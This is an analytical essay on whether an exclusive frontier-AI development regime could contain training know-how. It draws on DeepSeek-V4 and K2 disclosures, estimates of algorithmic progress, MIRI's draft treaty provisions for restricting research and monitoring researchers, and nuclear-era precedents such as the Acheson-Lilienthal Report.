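# Containing frontier AI know-how and monitoring AI researchers under an exclusive development regime

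## What frontier training know-how is and what an exclusive regime would have to hold

Frontier training means training general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. A few companies do it today, most of them in the United States and China. Several proposals would replace this open competition with an exclusive development regime, under which only one sanctioned body (a state, a coalition or an international project) could do frontier training, or nobody could while a halt lasts. Such a regime could lock up the chips and the finished models on its first day, but the people who had trained those models would still know how to do it.

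Know-how here means everything a team needs to do frontier training well, apart from chips, power and the finished model. It has three layers. The first is published ideas, which anybody can read in papers and open code. The second is the private code and recipes on company servers: data filters, training software and records of what failed. The third is the staff's personal skill, which includes tacit knowledge, the part they have not written down and perhaps cannot.

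### One model, from raw text to final tests

The Chinese company DeepSeek is a good case to follow because it published a long technical account of its latest major model, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), but still withheld a good deal. The leading American companies disclose much less. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a yearly scoring of what AI developers disclose, OpenAI, Google and xAI earned no points for basic model information, such as size and architecture. DeepSeek's engineers estimate that V4-Pro, the larger of the two V4 models, is about three to six months behind the best closed models in reasoning.

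The work starts with data. A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one), and V4-Pro trained on 33 trillion tokens. DeepSeek's two-paragraph section on this data lists the kinds of material used (web pages, mathematics, code and long documents, with scientific papers a priority) and mentions filters against templated and machine-generated web text. It omits the sources, the share of each kind and how the filters work. Such omissions are normal. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes most downloadable models as released with the training text, its processing and the full recipe either undisclosed or only partly documented. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the source of the Stanford scores, places training data and training compute among the subjects on which companies are most opaque.

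DeepSeek published nearly all the settings for pre-training, the long run that uses most of the computation. V4-Pro has 61 layers and 1.6 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), of which 49 billion are active for any one token. The learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the parameters, peaks at 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ and ends at a tenth of that. Training passages grow from about 4,000 tokens to a million. Some details are still vague. For example, V4-Pro began with a "longer" stage of one kind of attention than the smaller V4-Flash did, but DeepSeek does not say how long it lasted.

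The model's prediction error also kept jumping during the run, and going back to an earlier saved copy helped only for a while. The engineers traced the jumps to extreme values in the layers that route each token to a few specialised sub-networks out of several hundred. They fixed the problem by choosing the sub-networks with a slightly older copy of the parameters and by clamping certain values, some of them to between −10 and 10. Both remedies worked, though *DeepSeek-V4* says the team doesn't fully understand why. The remedies are now public, but the automatic system that detects a jump and switches on the first remedy is described in only a few sentences, which give a reader much less than the code would. Whatever led someone to suspect the routing exists only in that person's memory, if they still remember it.

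After pre-training, the model can continue a text but is not yet much of an assistant. Post-training fixes that. DeepSeek trained separate specialists for mathematics, coding, agent work and other fields, first on good examples and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. It then combined more than ten specialists into one model by distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). In DeepSeek's version the student writes an answer and training pulls its probabilities for each next token towards those of the teachers. The quantity to minimise is

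$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \, D_{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $\pi_{E_i}$ is the i-th teacher, $D_{KL}$ measures how far apart two probability distributions lie, and $w_i$ sets how much that teacher counts. Anyone competent can program this. The values of $w_i$ are missing, though, and the practice tasks and scoring rubrics, which probably matter more, appear only in general terms.

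DeepSeek has its own tests in addition to the benchmarks everybody reports, which make evaluation look like the most public stage. More than 50 of its engineers supplied about 200 coding tasks from their daily work, of which 30 passed quality checks, and human judges compared models blind on 30 Chinese office tasks. The company also asked 85 of its developers and researchers whether V4-Pro could be their main coding model, and 52% said yes. Without such tests, an outsider who copied the recipe would find it harder to tell whether the copy was any good.

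Developers partly choose how much of this know-how stays private. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence released nearly everything with *K2-Horizon* (2026): six models, 380 copies saved during training, 21.6 terabytes of training data, logs of 58 training runs and 17 code repositories. It also published its data pipelines, which it describes as the part of development that open releases most rarely disclose. In the team's own tests, the largest model ranked first or second on most coding and agent benchmarks against four downloadable rivals from the same period, but it was clearly weak in expert-level science. The release puts a large part of the know-how that developers usually keep private beyond the reach of any future regime, at least for models of this standard.

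Skill is harder to release. When the K2 Team applied its mathematics training to a late version of its smallest model, the model's outputs lost their variety and learning broke down, so the team alternated mathematics with coding. Readers now know a remedy for that one model. The team's published timeline leaves out the gaps between stages, when people were preparing data and trying variants, and they probably exercised much of their judgement then.

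The large companies have become less open without any regime requiring it. The average score in the Stanford index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Some of that drop occurred because the 2025 edition changed its indicators and made several stricter, but companies also disclosed less. Stanford (2025) noted that Meta published no technical report for its flagship Llama 4, and Wan and colleagues found companies withholding facts that they had disclosed a year earlier.

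### Chips, weights and know-how

A regime could keep control of any one of these and lose the others. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever copies them has the model. DeepSeek gives V4's weights away. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes post-training the DeepSeek-V4 family on an Ascend SuperPOD, a cluster of Huawei's AI chips, so people with their own machines and skill were able to use the weights. The download does not include DeepSeek's training text, filters or failed experiments. Someone with only the weights can run and adapt V4 but may be far from able to build its successor.

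Know-how can't be used to train a frontier model without chips. The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per active parameter per token, which gives V4-Pro roughly 10²⁵ FLOP. The capacity of a cluster is usually stated in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. If each chip ran at 40% of its peak rate, 3,000 H100-equivalents would need about three months for that run. This is a rough estimate, and DeepSeek's actual hardware and efficiency will have differed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, considers a similar scale of thousands of AI chips in use for several months. It also treats models, data and code as sensitive and in need of protection from theft, whatever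 happens to the chips.

Guarding chips alone would become less effective over time because of algorithmic progress, meaning improvement in methods that lowers the computation needed to reach a given capability. Before post-training, V4-Flash beat the equivalent version of DeepSeek's earlier V3.2 on most benchmarks, with 284 billion parameters against 671 billion. DeepSeek credits better architecture, data and training. The comparison illustrates algorithmic progress but doesn't measure it, because the computation used in training also depends on how much text a model reads. As methods improve, a fixed cap on computation allows more capable models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in the United States, contains a draft treaty with such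 a cap. The treaty would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a tenth of V4-Pro's training computation on the estimate above, and require approval and monitoring from 10²² upwards. Scher and colleagues expect models trained right at the limit to be more capable by the time any treaty takes effect, perhaps much more.

### Three forms of regime

MIRI's draft takes the form of a halt. Frontier training stops everywhere, possibly for decades, and certain lines of AI work become restricted research, which is either allowed only under monitoring or banned. Only inspectors and people doing permitted work are inside the regime. Everyone else who knows how to train a frontier model has to find another occupation, or at least another research topic, and stay with it. In return, nobody can lawfully develop new frontier recipes, and the old ones age. The halt has to cover every country that could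 catch up, though. Scher and colleagues reckon that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months, which is close to DeepSeek's own account of its lag.

In a joint international project, frontier training continues in one place under shared control. Its researchers work beside colleagues from rival states and must keep what they learn within the project. Researchers outside it, in every member country, must join or give up frontier work. Know-how keeps growing, and so does the number of people who have it. A member state that left would take home a trained team, whereas under a halt it would have only experts trained before the halt began.

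A national project gives the monopoly to one government. Its staff would presumably work under secrecy rules like those of weapons laboratories, and the state could hire everyone else within its borders or forbid them from doing frontier development. Researchers abroad have not agreed to the monopoly, so it is exclusive only at home unless the government can also deny rivals the chips, the code and the people. The project also has to keep its secrets from foreign states that are actively trying to steal them. Licensing, another common proposal, lets several approved developers continue and so falls outside the definition of an exclusive regime, although licensed companies would have many of the same secrets to keep.

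### How know-how gets out

Whichever form a government chose, it would have to watch at least six routes.

- Publication. Papers, talks and released code cannot be called back, so a ban on publishing protects only what comes afterwards. DeepSeek's clamping remedy came this way: its engineers cite OpenAI for it.
- Theft. An intruder or a disloyal employee copies code, data recipes or run records. This can empty the private layer in one go, but the thief may lack the skill to use what is in it.
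- Staff who move. They take their skill with them, and their memory of the private layer as well. The author list of *DeepSeek-V4* names well over 200 researchers and engineers, and asterisks mark ten who had already left the team.
- Independent rediscovery. Outsiders with the same problem find the same answer, or a different one that works. Nobody has leaked anything, so secrecy rules do not help. How often this happens, and how fast, matters a great deal to whether containment is worth attempting.
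- Distillation by outsiders. Anyone who can query a model can collect its answers and train another model on them. This transfers some of the abilities and little of the recipe. DeepSeek's in-house method used the teachers' full probabilities over every possible next token, which a paying customer does not normally see, so an outsider's version would usually be cruder. The route stays open for as long as the sanctioned body lets the public use its model.
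- AI systems that can do the research. Automated AI research is research in which AI systems do most or all of the work that human researchers did. If a model became good enough at it, people outside the regime could use the model to work out methods that they had never learned. A copy of that model's weights would then carry much of the know-how with it, and a government could no longer guard the two separately.

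## The case for restricting research and tracking researchers

Scher and colleagues' main reason for controlling research as well as chips is that better methods weaken any fixed cap on computation. Under their draft agreement of November 2025, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The motive, according to MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026, is that anyone who builds such a system with present methods will most likely cause a catastrophe.

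The four authors call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but they see three dangers in letting it continue. The first is steady improvement, which cuts the computation needed for a given capability to about a third each year. The second is a sudden jump. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brought a 7.2-fold saving by itself, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress, and another such invention might come with little warning. The third is that researchers might succeed with a different approach to AI that needs far fewer chips. People learn from much less data than current models do, which suggests to Scher and colleagues that far more efficient algorithms are possible.

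### How fast better methods erode a compute limit

The draft's ban starts at 10²⁴ FLOP, and training runs below 10²² need no approval or monitoring. Suppose a certain capability takes 10²⁴ FLOP today and the requirement falls by a factor of $r$ each year. The number of years until it takes only 10²² is

$$t = \frac{\ln 100}{\ln r}$$

At the threefold rate, $t$ is about 4.2 years. By then, a team working without inspection could reach a capability that required a training run at the legal maximum when the agreement began.

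The amount of hardware needed also falls. At the same rate, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a model that needed 10,000 H100 chips in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024. The draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored, which is about what a well-funded university lab owns. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* estimates that 16 H100s would need 730 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, long enough that someone might notice. At that speed, they would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week.

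Governments could keep tightening the limits instead. By MIRI's figures, an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most home computers, so 16 of them match roughly 50 to 160 home computers. If governments cut the limit threefold every year, it would fall to the capacity of a single home computer in about three and a half to four and a half years. This estimate ignores memory, which would make serious training on one machine much harder. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether anyone could monitor consumer computers, and they consider such monitoring morally undesirable in any case.

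The threefold figure may be too low. It covers models from 2012 to 2023 and counts only pre-training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, lists three estimates of about three- to fourfold a year, but two analyses from December 2025 give higher rates.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then assumed that capability $C$ depends on training computation $F$ in this way:

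$$C = k \ln F + b$$

Here $k$ is the gain from extra computation and $b$ is the quality of the methods. They estimated $k$ from three families of Meta's Llama models, because models within each family use the same methods and differ only in scale. The average $k$ was 0.168. Among frontier models $b$ rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed fell each year by a factor of $e^{0.297/0.168}$, or about six. The range around that figure runs from 1 (no improvement) to 50, largely because $k$ is so uncertain. Two of the Llama families give rates of four- and fivefold, and the third gives twentyfold.

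The other analysis, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), estimates how quickly later developers match an existing capability with less computation, which is closer to what a regime has to fear. The author tracked the smallest training run that had reached each of several capability levels on a benchmark index. The computation required fell by a median of 16-fold a year and a weighted average of about 60-fold. The author's best guess for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

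The method is shaky, with estimated declines ranging from about twofold a year for one capability level to nearly 30,000-fold for another. In the comments under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic objected that later models are more likely to have been tuned to benchmarks, and that reasoning models need less training because they compute more when they answer. The critic still thought threefold a year was too low. For models at the level of DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp, the critic forecast a decline of about thirteenfold over the year to September 2026, but expected that number to overstate real catch-up.

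| Source of the rate | Yearly fall in computation needed | Years until 10²⁴ FLOP becomes 10²² |
|---|---|---|
| Rate used by Scher and colleagues | 3-fold | 4.2 |
| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 6-fold | 2.6 |
| MIRI, median | 16-fold | 1.7 |
| MIRI, author's best guess | 20-fold | 1.5 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60-fold | 1.1 |

All these rates come from years in which companies could run as many experiments as they could pay for. Under a halt, researchers would have far less computation for testing ideas, and nobody knows how much that alone would slow them. Ho and colleagues also warn that the rate may depend on scale. If small training runs improve more slowly than large ones, the lower threshold would remain effective for longer. However, catch-up often relies on distillation from a stronger model, and the draft lets people keep using models made before the agreement, so outsiders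 could still distill from those. If progress ran at even the slowest rate in the table, a fixed cap would lose most of its effect within five years, but Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades.

### What Article VIII would forbid

Article VIII of the draft is meant to stop the erosion at its source. It covers four kinds of restricted research:

- training methods that would significantly raise the capability of general-purpose AI towards superintelligence, or dramatically cut the computation it needs
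- methods for training across scattered machines outside monitored facilities, or for evading the FLOP limits
- advances in making AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

The chip provisions exist because hardware progress has a similar effect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the growth in computation per dollar at about 1.3-fold a year, on top of the gain from algorithms. More efficient chips also use less electricity, which would make a secret data centre harder to find. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, stays legal as long as it does not advance general abilities.

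An international office, the Research Controls division, would sort restricted research into two classes. Controlled research could continue, but the national government would have to monitor it and open it to the division's review. Banned research would have to stop everywhere. Under the draft, member states also could not assist, encourage or share banned research, including by funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it. The list is long so that nobody can evade the ban by splitting a project between countries. If a company in one country hired someone in a second to operate chips in a third, all three governments would be responsible.

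Much depends on where the division draws the line between restricted and permitted research. DeepSeek's fix for the jumps in V4's training error made a very large run more stable, but it is hard to say whether that "significantly" raises capability. In such cases, researchers could ask the division for a ruling. According to MIRI, officials could also change the boundaries of restricted research immediately if delay posed a security risk, and the change would stand for thirty days unless the governing council objected.

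It is also difficult to decide whether restrictions should cover work on data. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, suggests in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that most of what people call algorithmic progress might come from better data. If so, a ban on new algorithms alone would miss much of the problem. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of the draft, defines frontier methods to include data curation and data generation. This broad definition makes the ban more effective, but it also covers people who filter web pages or write practice problems and have never designed an algorithm.

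The draft gives inspectors one way to detect banned research through its results. Teams doing permitted training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would probably have to use only whitelisted methods that predate the agreement. If inspectors found an unfamiliar method in such a run, they would have evidence of banned research. They would miss a discovery that a researcher never used or used only on unmonitored chips.

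In their draft, Scher and colleagues draw on several precedents, including American nuclear secrecy law. Under the US Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can forbid inventors from disclosing or using their own inventions. At the Asilomar conference of 1975, biologists agreed on guidelines that ruled out certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments begin by restricting publication and funding because "most researchers want to be law-abiding, gainfully employed citizens". That is plausible for most people in the field, and these restrictions would leave the police and intelligence services with a much smaller group to worry about.

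### Article IX and the people it would watch

Under Article IX, each government would create or empower an agency to oversee the restrictions. The agency would keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields so that those researchers know what is restricted. It would penalise people and organisations that did restricted research. It would also run a secure channel for reporting forbidden methods discovered by accident during permitted work, so that it could contain them.

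A national agency might ignore cheating by its own government, so the draft adds international checks. American and Chinese officials could interview people who had worked on restricted topics or were working on topics close to them, possibly with the researcher's home state supervising. Officials could also monitor those people's employment status and place permanent auditors inside high-risk organisations, including former AI companies. These are examples of measures the Research Controls division might adopt.

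The earlier *Article IX*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, provides for monitoring researchers' "whereabouts" as well as their employment status. The November text omits "whereabouts". The difference matters to researchers because an official can confirm someone's job with an occasional letter to an employer, but needs travel records or continuous reporting to know where that person is.

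Scher and colleagues write that penalties may need to be severe. In a footnote, they suggest governments might consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. They also want incentives, and cite the International Science and Technology Center, which kept former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work. Under their proposal, whistleblowers could get asylum, and contracts could not stop them from disclosing violations.

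The paper acknowledges that small projects might escape these controls. A determined intelligence service would probably notice a large team with many AI chips, but a few people exploring an unusual approach on ordinary hardware would be much harder to find. This gap is awkward because unusual approaches are one of the three dangers the research ban is meant to address.

Tracking would come well before any ban. MIRI sketches a path to adoption in which the United States and China begin tracking AI hardware and research within their own borders in the first stage, while their joint commitments are still limited to matters such as cyberattacks.

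### Counting the researchers

The plan is practical only if the people who matter are few. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of top AI companies at about 5,000. They started from the published contributor lists for six models:

| Model | People listed |
|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 (Google) | 1,135 |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 559 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 470 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 199 |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | 177 |
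| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | 168 |
| Total | 2,708 |

They then nearly doubled the total to allow for companies such as Anthropic and xAI, which do not publish enough detail. The result is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Contributor lists leave out people who did the same work on earlier models and have since moved on but still have their skills.

The core group likely numbers in the hundreds. The draft cites David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI research lab, who said in a 2025 interview that he would give a huge computing budget for a frontier model to very few people, and put their number at "sub-150". That figure counts only the people one executive would trust. Many others could probably do the job less well, or learn to do it well, and a government trying to contain the knowledge has to worry about them too.

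The numbers are much larger outside the companies. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Ten of the main chip-related companies employ 896,000 people, though only a small share do research that Article VIII would cover, and Scher and colleagues suggest monitoring those companies instead of their individual staff. Millions or tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, had 8 million users in April 2025. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to restricted research.

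Interviewing 5,000 people once a year means about 20 interviews per working day, which a modest agency could manage. Interviewing 70,000 would mean about 280 a day. Neither is impossible for two large states. It would be harder to judge from an hour's conversation whether a capable mathematician had told the truth.

### Researchers who leave, and governments that abuse their powers

If a few hundred people matter most, a few departures could do a lot of damage. MIRI concedes in a reply to critics that even a handful of researchers moving to a country outside the agreement would give that country's programme disproportionate capability. Under its proposal, member states would make it illegal for their people to assist banned research anywhere in the world, and those who moved abroad to do it would risk arrest. Governments would discourage researchers with sensitive knowledge from travelling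 to rogue states. They would also pay former AI developers to do safer research, so that a rogue state would have to offer more to hire them.

This stops short of an exit ban, in which a state forbids a person to leave the country. A threat of arrest also means little to someone who never plans to return and whose new government won't hand them over. MIRI argues more persuasively that a coalition of the United States, China and their close allies would control almost all production of advanced AI chips, so emigrants would arrive in a country with few machines to work on.

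MIRI accepts that research outside the coalition could, in the extreme case, cancel the coalition's advantage in computation, but expects this to take many years. This seems to conflict with its colleague's estimate of a 16- to 60-fold yearly improvement. The two are compatible if rapid catch-up depends on large experiments and on stronger models to copy, since a country short of chips would have less access to both.

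Scher and colleagues also accept that a government could abuse the power to track researchers and monitor their work, but they consider continuing the race a far greater authoritarian risk than the agreement. They expect it to lead to a private company building superintelligence with little public oversight, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of the technology. They add that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance and restricts nuclear publications, and they propose safeguards such as narrow legal powers, transparency and joint control by several states.

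The comparison works only for readers who expect superintelligence fairly soon. To someone who doubts that it is coming, the proposal adds surveillance powers immediately in return for a speculative benefit. The interview safeguard also has a gap. Having the home state supervise the questioning can protect a researcher from foreign officials, but not from the researcher's own government. The draft's offer of asylum to whistleblowers helps only those who manage to leave their country.

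### Secrecy for a national project, and licences

Supporters of a national project instead want to control know-how to stay ahead of foreign rivals. Scher and colleagues place Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 proposal among plans to race ahead while slowing opponents. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his essay series *Situational Awareness* that American AI companies were guarding their methods far too loosely and that the government would end up running the work as a national security project.

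Rapid algorithmic progress also strengthens the case for secrecy. At the threefold annual rate, obtaining two years of unpublished methods would help a rival as much as having nine times as many chips. At the sixfold rate, it would be like having 36 times as many. One successful theft could therefore undo much of the effect of export controls on hardware. The restrictions would fall mainly on the project's own staff, who could continue their research if they accepted vetting and secrecy, whereas the halt would end the careers of most people doing the same work.

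Governments could also license AI development. Scher and colleagues mention such proposals, which would regulate the activity and the organisations that carry it out. Licensing individual researchers, as doctors are licensed, would go further, and Article IX does not require it. The plan to monitor employment status under Article IX would still need a list of names, including people who left the field years ago, because the article covers anyone who has previously worked on restricted topics.

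## The case for controlling chips and leaving researchers free

Many people who want governments to be able to restrain AI would rather control chips than researchers. They argue that ideas spread whatever a government does, whereas chips are physical objects that can't be sent over the internet. Scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb made a similar argument as the Second World War ended, when they told the US government that it could not keep the knowledge to itself for long and should seek international control of uranium.

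### Secrecy and uranium, 1945 and 1946

Five weeks before the first atomic bomb test, seven scientists at the bomb project's Chicago laboratory warned the government that secrecy would protect the United States for no more than "a few years" (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945, *The Franck Report*). The basic physics was common knowledge, and Soviet scientists had enough experience to retrace the American steps. After the war, the project's staff would scatter to universities, where many would go on working on related problems. The seven guessed that other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight or ten to draw level. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. That fits the guess, but spies had helped, so the date is weak evidence of how fast physicists can rediscover a method unaided.

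Franck and colleagues didn't think the United States could monopolize uranium ore either, since a country covering a fifth of the world's land probably had some. They proposed either of two forms of international control. In the first, resident agents would ration ore at the mines, leaving each country too little to make bomb material on a large scale. This was simple, but it ruled out nuclear power. In the second, countries could mine as much uranium as they liked while an international body tracked every pound, which would require more trust. Proposals for AI chips involve much the same choice between capping computation and monitoring how people use it.

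The following year, a five-member State Department advisory board that included Robert Oppenheimer worked out a fuller plan in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946). The board started from the idea of inspecting national programmes but unanimously rejected it as the main safeguard. A single uranium separation plant would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to question people of any rank and check "the location and employment of scientists and many technologists, probably including students". The board expected Americans to find this as obnoxious as anyone else would. The earlier version of MIRI's Article IX included much the same checks on AI researchers.

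The board wanted an international Atomic Development Authority to own the uranium mines and the dangerous plants. Nations and private laboratories would be free to do any research except on atomic explosives. Barnard and colleagues thought attempts to confine human inquiry were "doomed to failure" and led to inquisitions and secret police.

Ownership would make cheating easier to spot. Under an inspection system, officials would have to work out whether a lawful mine had an unlawful purpose. The board's plan would ban anyone else from opening a mine, and *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* says such an operation would be illegal whatever the motive.

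The board also expected a pure police force to attract the sort of man who had joined the Prohibition squads, and thought such a force would soon know too little to recognise a new way of cheating. An authority that built reactors and did its own research could hire good scientists, who would learn what other laboratories were doing through their normal work with them. Under a halt on frontier AI, expert inspectors would be needed but hard to recruit, because there would be no frontier work to offer them. They would be easier to recruit for a joint international project.

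The plan was never tried. The Soviet Union blocked a later version, the Baruch Plan, at the United Nations, according to Wikipedia's *Acheson–Lilienthal Report*. The original plan also depended on the physical fact that uranium was indispensable for atomic energy. Barnard and colleagues admitted that control would be vastly harder if anyone could get atomic energy from clay or iron.

### Why chips look like uranium

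*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the most detailed case for controlling AI chips the way governments control uranium, and gives four reasons. Large training runs are detectable, because they need thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. Chips are excludable, which means whoever holds them can keep others from using them. Officials can count chips and measure their speed. Finally, the supply chain depends on very few firms: the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced lithography machines, TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the leading AI chips, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors.

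The same team rated the other things that go into AI:

| | Computing power | Data | Algorithms | Talent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium |

Algorithms are hard to control because a paper, once released, takes almost no effort to copy. Sastry and colleagues mention the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict RSA, an encryption method. They also worry that rules against sharing information mainly hinder people who obey the law.

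Controlling people looks more feasible in the ratings than one might expect, since talent scores higher than algorithms on two of the four properties and lower on only one. But part of the objection to controlling talent is moral. Sastry and colleagues think privacy and freedom of thought and association rightly limit what a government may do to researchers. Controlling chips raises fewer such problems because a regime can leave nearly everyone's computer alone. The team estimates that data-centre AI chips made up about one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022.

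In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence*, Miotti (2023) turned this approach into a draft treaty. States would ban AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP, the same ceiling that Scher and colleagues later chose, and regulate those above 10²¹. They would report the locations of their large concentrations of advanced hardware and meet at least once a year to review the ceiling. Miotti expects algorithms to improve and would respond mainly by lowering the threshold.

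Most of the world's AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centres, according to Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026), although smuggled chips and military sites could escape the count. But the proposed controls are less certain to work than their supporters sometimes suggest. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) criticises current policies for assuming, without demonstrating, that hardware controls are technically feasible. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) examines the mechanisms in detail but covers only specialised AI chips, leaving open whether someone could use consumer hardware to break an agreement.

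Most proposals for controlling chips also differ from the nuclear plan their advocates often cite, because they leave data centres with companies or governments and monitor what happens inside. A data centre lawfully serving customers can look much like one secretly training a model, so inspectors again have to judge how people use a legal facility. Barnard and colleagues rejected such a system as the main safeguard. An international body that owned the largest clusters would be closer to their plan, and Sastry and colleagues discuss a joint "megaproject" as one option.

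### What better algorithms do to chip controls

Uranium remained essential for nuclear weapons, but the number of chips needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. If a single consumer graphics card were ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, AI would be in the clay-and-iron case, and Barnett writes that controlling chips would probably become infeasible.

Barnett therefore thinks governments would likely need some restrictions on research to hold AI back for more than a few months. His conclusion is unsurprising, since he works at MIRI and builds on its draft agreement. But Sastry and colleagues, who defend chip controls, also accept that better algorithms and cheaper hardware will gradually weaken those controls.

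Supporters of chip controls can partly answer the objection that any fixed level of capability gets cheaper over time. The best models may still need enormous clusters, as long as larger training runs keep producing better models. A few organisations would then stay ahead, and regulators could find them through their chips. The sanctioned body could use its lead to build defences before weaker actors caught up.

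How well chip controls work without limits on research depends on the form of the regime. A national or joint project could keep its lead for years with chip controls alone, provided its own research continued. A halt can't work this way, because it stops the leader while everyone else's methods improve. A ceiling on computation without limits on research therefore looks temporary. Supporters of a halt could still prefer a few years' delay to policing research, but they would have to say what they expect to accomplish in that time.

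Two other gaps have little to do with the pace of research. First, some risky models take only modest computing power to train. AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes, took fewer than 10²³ operations. Second, a finished model spreads far more easily than enriched uranium. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 graphics processors, according to Barnett, while a cluster of a few can run it. The weights of the leading downloadable models take up about one terabyte and fit on an ordinary hard drive. Even a government that had deleted such a model might be unable to prove it to a rival.

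### The case against controlling researchers at all

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that nonproliferation, their term for policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, would be harmful as well as hard to enforce. The knowledge is already widespread, they point out, and as costs fell, a government would need ever harsher measures to contain it. The restrictions would also leave the market to a few companies. If thousands of products then relied on the same few models, one flaw could affect all of them. A society that had counted on containment would also be badly prepared for a leak. Narayanan and Kapoor favor resilience instead, which would mean strengthening the systems that an attacker would have to get through.

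They oppose surveillance of data centres too, so they are not allies of the people who want to control chips. Sastry and colleagues take this objection seriously and cite warnings by Adam Thierer and Jeremy Howard, two critics of strict AI regulation, that monitoring computation could threaten civil liberties and give dangerous power to whoever controls it.

Controls on researchers add some harms. Scientists who dislike being watched may leave, and Barnett concedes that tracking would fail if they moved to countries that refused to cooperate. Sastry and colleagues note that even chip export rules can give researchers from certain backgrounds the impression that governments are targeting them personally. Researchers who depend on a state licence may also be less willing to refuse work. Google withdrew from Project Maven, a US defence contract, after its employees protested. Such protests would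 be harder if a government were the only lawful employer in the field and could end a protester's career.

A publication ban would also hinder safety research, because outsiders study open releases such as the K2 Team's and would lose access to the next one. Barnard and colleagues had a similar worry that forbidding further study of atomic weapons would be dangerous in itself, because nobody would know what was possible. For AI, the harm to safety research depends on how narrowly officials could draw the ban. Barnett hopes they could limit it to work that raises general capabilities. But safety researchers often need to train and alter models too, and a method that makes a model easier to control may also make it more useful.

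These arguments are persuasive if the danger is modest or arrives slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, which would leave time to find and repair weaknesses. But a small group can misuse a model before the wider economy adopts it. Sastry and colleagues favor few restrictions on researchers, but they argue that penalties after the fact are inadequate when the harm is too large for anyone to compensate. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that defenders will have the same tools as attackers. That may well be true for software, where people can often fix a flaw quickly, but it is less reassuring for an engineered disease.

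Even the board of 1946 made an exception for research on atomic explosives, which it reserved for the international authority because it thought national rivalry in that work too dangerous. Explosives were a small and fairly distinct part of nuclear science, so most physicists would have kept their freedom. An equivalent exception for AI would cover the search for more capable general models, which is the main work of the leading companies.

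### Four questions that divide the sides

People in this debate disagree partly about values, such as how much surveillance a given risk can justify, and partly about four questions on which there is some evidence.

The value of secrecy depends on how quickly competent outsiders can work out a frontier method without help. Franck and colleagues expected other nations to need only a few years to develop the atomic bomb. If AI teams need a few months to rediscover a method, secrecy achieves very little, and only a ban on the research itself could slow them.

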